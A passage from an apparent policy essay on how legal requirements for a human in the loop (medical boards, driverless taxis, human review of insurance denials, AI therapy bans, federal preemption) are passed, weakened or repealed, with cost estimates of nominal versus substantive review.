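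That board could shut down a business, whereas Utah's medical board could only write a letter. A requirement backed by an organised profession is therefore more likely to survive if the profession also holds legal power. Even then, a shock can force a change. According to Marketplace's interview with Allensworth, medical boards resisted remote consultations for years until demand during the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to give way. They still generally required doctors to be licensed in the patient's state.

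Unions have won some fights over driverless vehicles and lost others. California's legislature twice passed Teamsters-backed bills to require a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. Drivers' groups and transport unions objected, and she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

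### What accidents do to permission

Accidents can also lead regulators to require a human again. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and said one reason was that the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so the state had in effect restored a presence requirement for one company. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

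Waymo kept its permits and expanded. Company liability allows this kind of selective response, because a regulator can punish one operator without banning the technology. A fault in every company's cars at once, or a crash that killed dozens of people, would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

The public can lose trust in AI even if no disaster occurs. One critic of Utah's trial told KUER that introducing such programmes too quickly could damage public trust and add to an existing backlash against AI (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). A government that wants to remove a human requirement permanently may therefore do better by starting slowly, even if the system is ready.

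### New laws that require a person

While some states waive requirements, others are writing new ones. Health insurance has attracted the most attention, and Rinehart counted seven states with laws on it. Washington passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, according to Khan. Texas went further in 2025 and prohibited the use of algorithms to deny benefits.

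These laws let software approve claims but allow only people to refuse them. If an insurer receives a million claims and would refuse 10%, doctors have to review 100,000. The rule also changes which claims are worth refusing. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends ten minutes on a claim, the review costs $25, so the insurer loses money by refusing a $20 test. If the doctor spends five seconds, the review costs about 21 cents, so refusing the test saves money.

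Therapy laws require much more human time because they reserve the whole conversation for a person, as licensing does. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar restriction that year. Rhode Island's 2026 law, in Khan's summary, lets AI support mental healthcare but not replace therapeutic functions.

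Laws restricting AI therapy are also easy to avoid. A state can fine a company that advertises an AI therapist, but it can hardly stop people from describing their problems to a general chatbot at home. If AI therapy worked well, many patients would use it regardless of the law. The statutes could remain in force for decades and still preserve only part of the work for human therapists.

Legislators have proposed more human-review requirements for employment decisions than they have enacted. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. A 2026 bill, as Khan describes it, would require the human reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker. This would take far longer than just approving the software's recommendation.

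California's privacy agency has issued regulations for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and firing. From January 2027, these businesses must meet duties such as notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The duties don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore choose between paying for a substantive review and complying with the rules for automated decisions.

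Other laws require much less. Virginia requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Kentucky made human review of government algorithms depend on the risk and the use. In some weaker bills, Khan notes, any human review of a healthcare document would exempt a business from disclosing that it used AI, so even a brief look could be enough. Stronger bills also tend to lose their most demanding parts. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure barred performance targets that might push workers to accept a model's recommendations, but a later version dropped the ban.

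This pattern makes sense if legislators want to show that a person is in charge without making anyone pay for much of that person's time. It also means the number of new laws overstates how much work they protect.

### Federal attempts to override the states

AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws.

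An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a court will strike one down only if it conflicts with the constitution or a federal statute. In 2026, states continued to pass laws requiring an accountable human, including Washington State's insurance law. The near-unanimous Senate vote also shows that a majority for a broad override is hard to assemble, because governors and legislators of both parties dislike losing power to the federal government.

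Even a successful override might leave in place the requirements that matter most for growth. The House provision targeted laws that regulate AI and exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable systems. Old rules are safer from such an override because they were written without AI in mind. Texas's rule that an engineer must prepare and seal a plan, for example, doesn't mention AI and would probably survive, while a 2026 law that requires a doctor to review an algorithm's decision might not.

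### Which requirements are most likely to survive

A constitutional basis gives the strongest protection. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so federal judges would probably still be human even if evidence showed that software decides cases better. But protecting the office of judge doesn't guarantee its workload. Legislatures can move minor cases out of court, as Britain did with online convictions, and companies can choose arbitration. A country could therefore keep human judges for centuries while they decided a shrinking share of its disputes.

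A rule is also hard to avoid if an official can withhold something people need in a particular place, such as a building permit or permission to take off. This kind of local enforcement protects the requirement for an engineer's seal better than it protects a ban on AI therapy. But it isn't enough by itself to make a requirement last. Taxis are as local as bridges, and several states no longer require them to have a human driver.

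The rule requiring a taxi driver was vulnerable to repeal because there was no cheap way to comply with it. The driver's wages are a large part of the fare, and better software can't reduce the hours the driver must spend in the car. A company that sells driverless taxis therefore can't do business until the rule is repealed. By contrast, an engineering firm that dislikes the sealing rule can shorten its reviews, buy better checking software or persuade its board to accept sampling. Each of these reduces the pressure for repeal.

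Organised groups can keep even an expensive rule in place, as airline pilots have done. They do best when they have legal power or can stop work, and when voters share their fears. They are least effective when a government can start with a small exception that hardly affects their income, such as one for renewing prescriptions for common medicines. A series of such exceptions could eventually leave little of the original rule, even if no legislature votes to repeal it.

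On these tests, the requirement for a company officer's certificate should last a very long time, because it takes a few days a year and reassures investors. The engineer's seal also looks likely to last, though the reviews behind it will probably get shorter. The requirement for two pilots in large airliners could last for decades if passengers and unions continue to want it. Requirements for a human driver or a doctor's signature on routine renewals are likely to disappear first, at different speeds in different states. These forecasts rest on a handful of cases, and a large accident or a very successful trial could change the order.

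A cheap, nominal requirement may last longest because it obstructs so little. If 16 million designs a year each need a ten-hour review at $150 an hour, the rule costs $24 billion a year, and somebody will pay lobbyists to get it repealed. If each review takes five seconds, the labour costs about $3.3 million a year, and hardly anyone will bother to fight the rule. It then stays in force, people still believe that somebody checks the designs, and the profession keeps its title. A scandal could force the signers to read what they sign, as happened with foreclosures, and the requirement would again be expensive enough to fight over.
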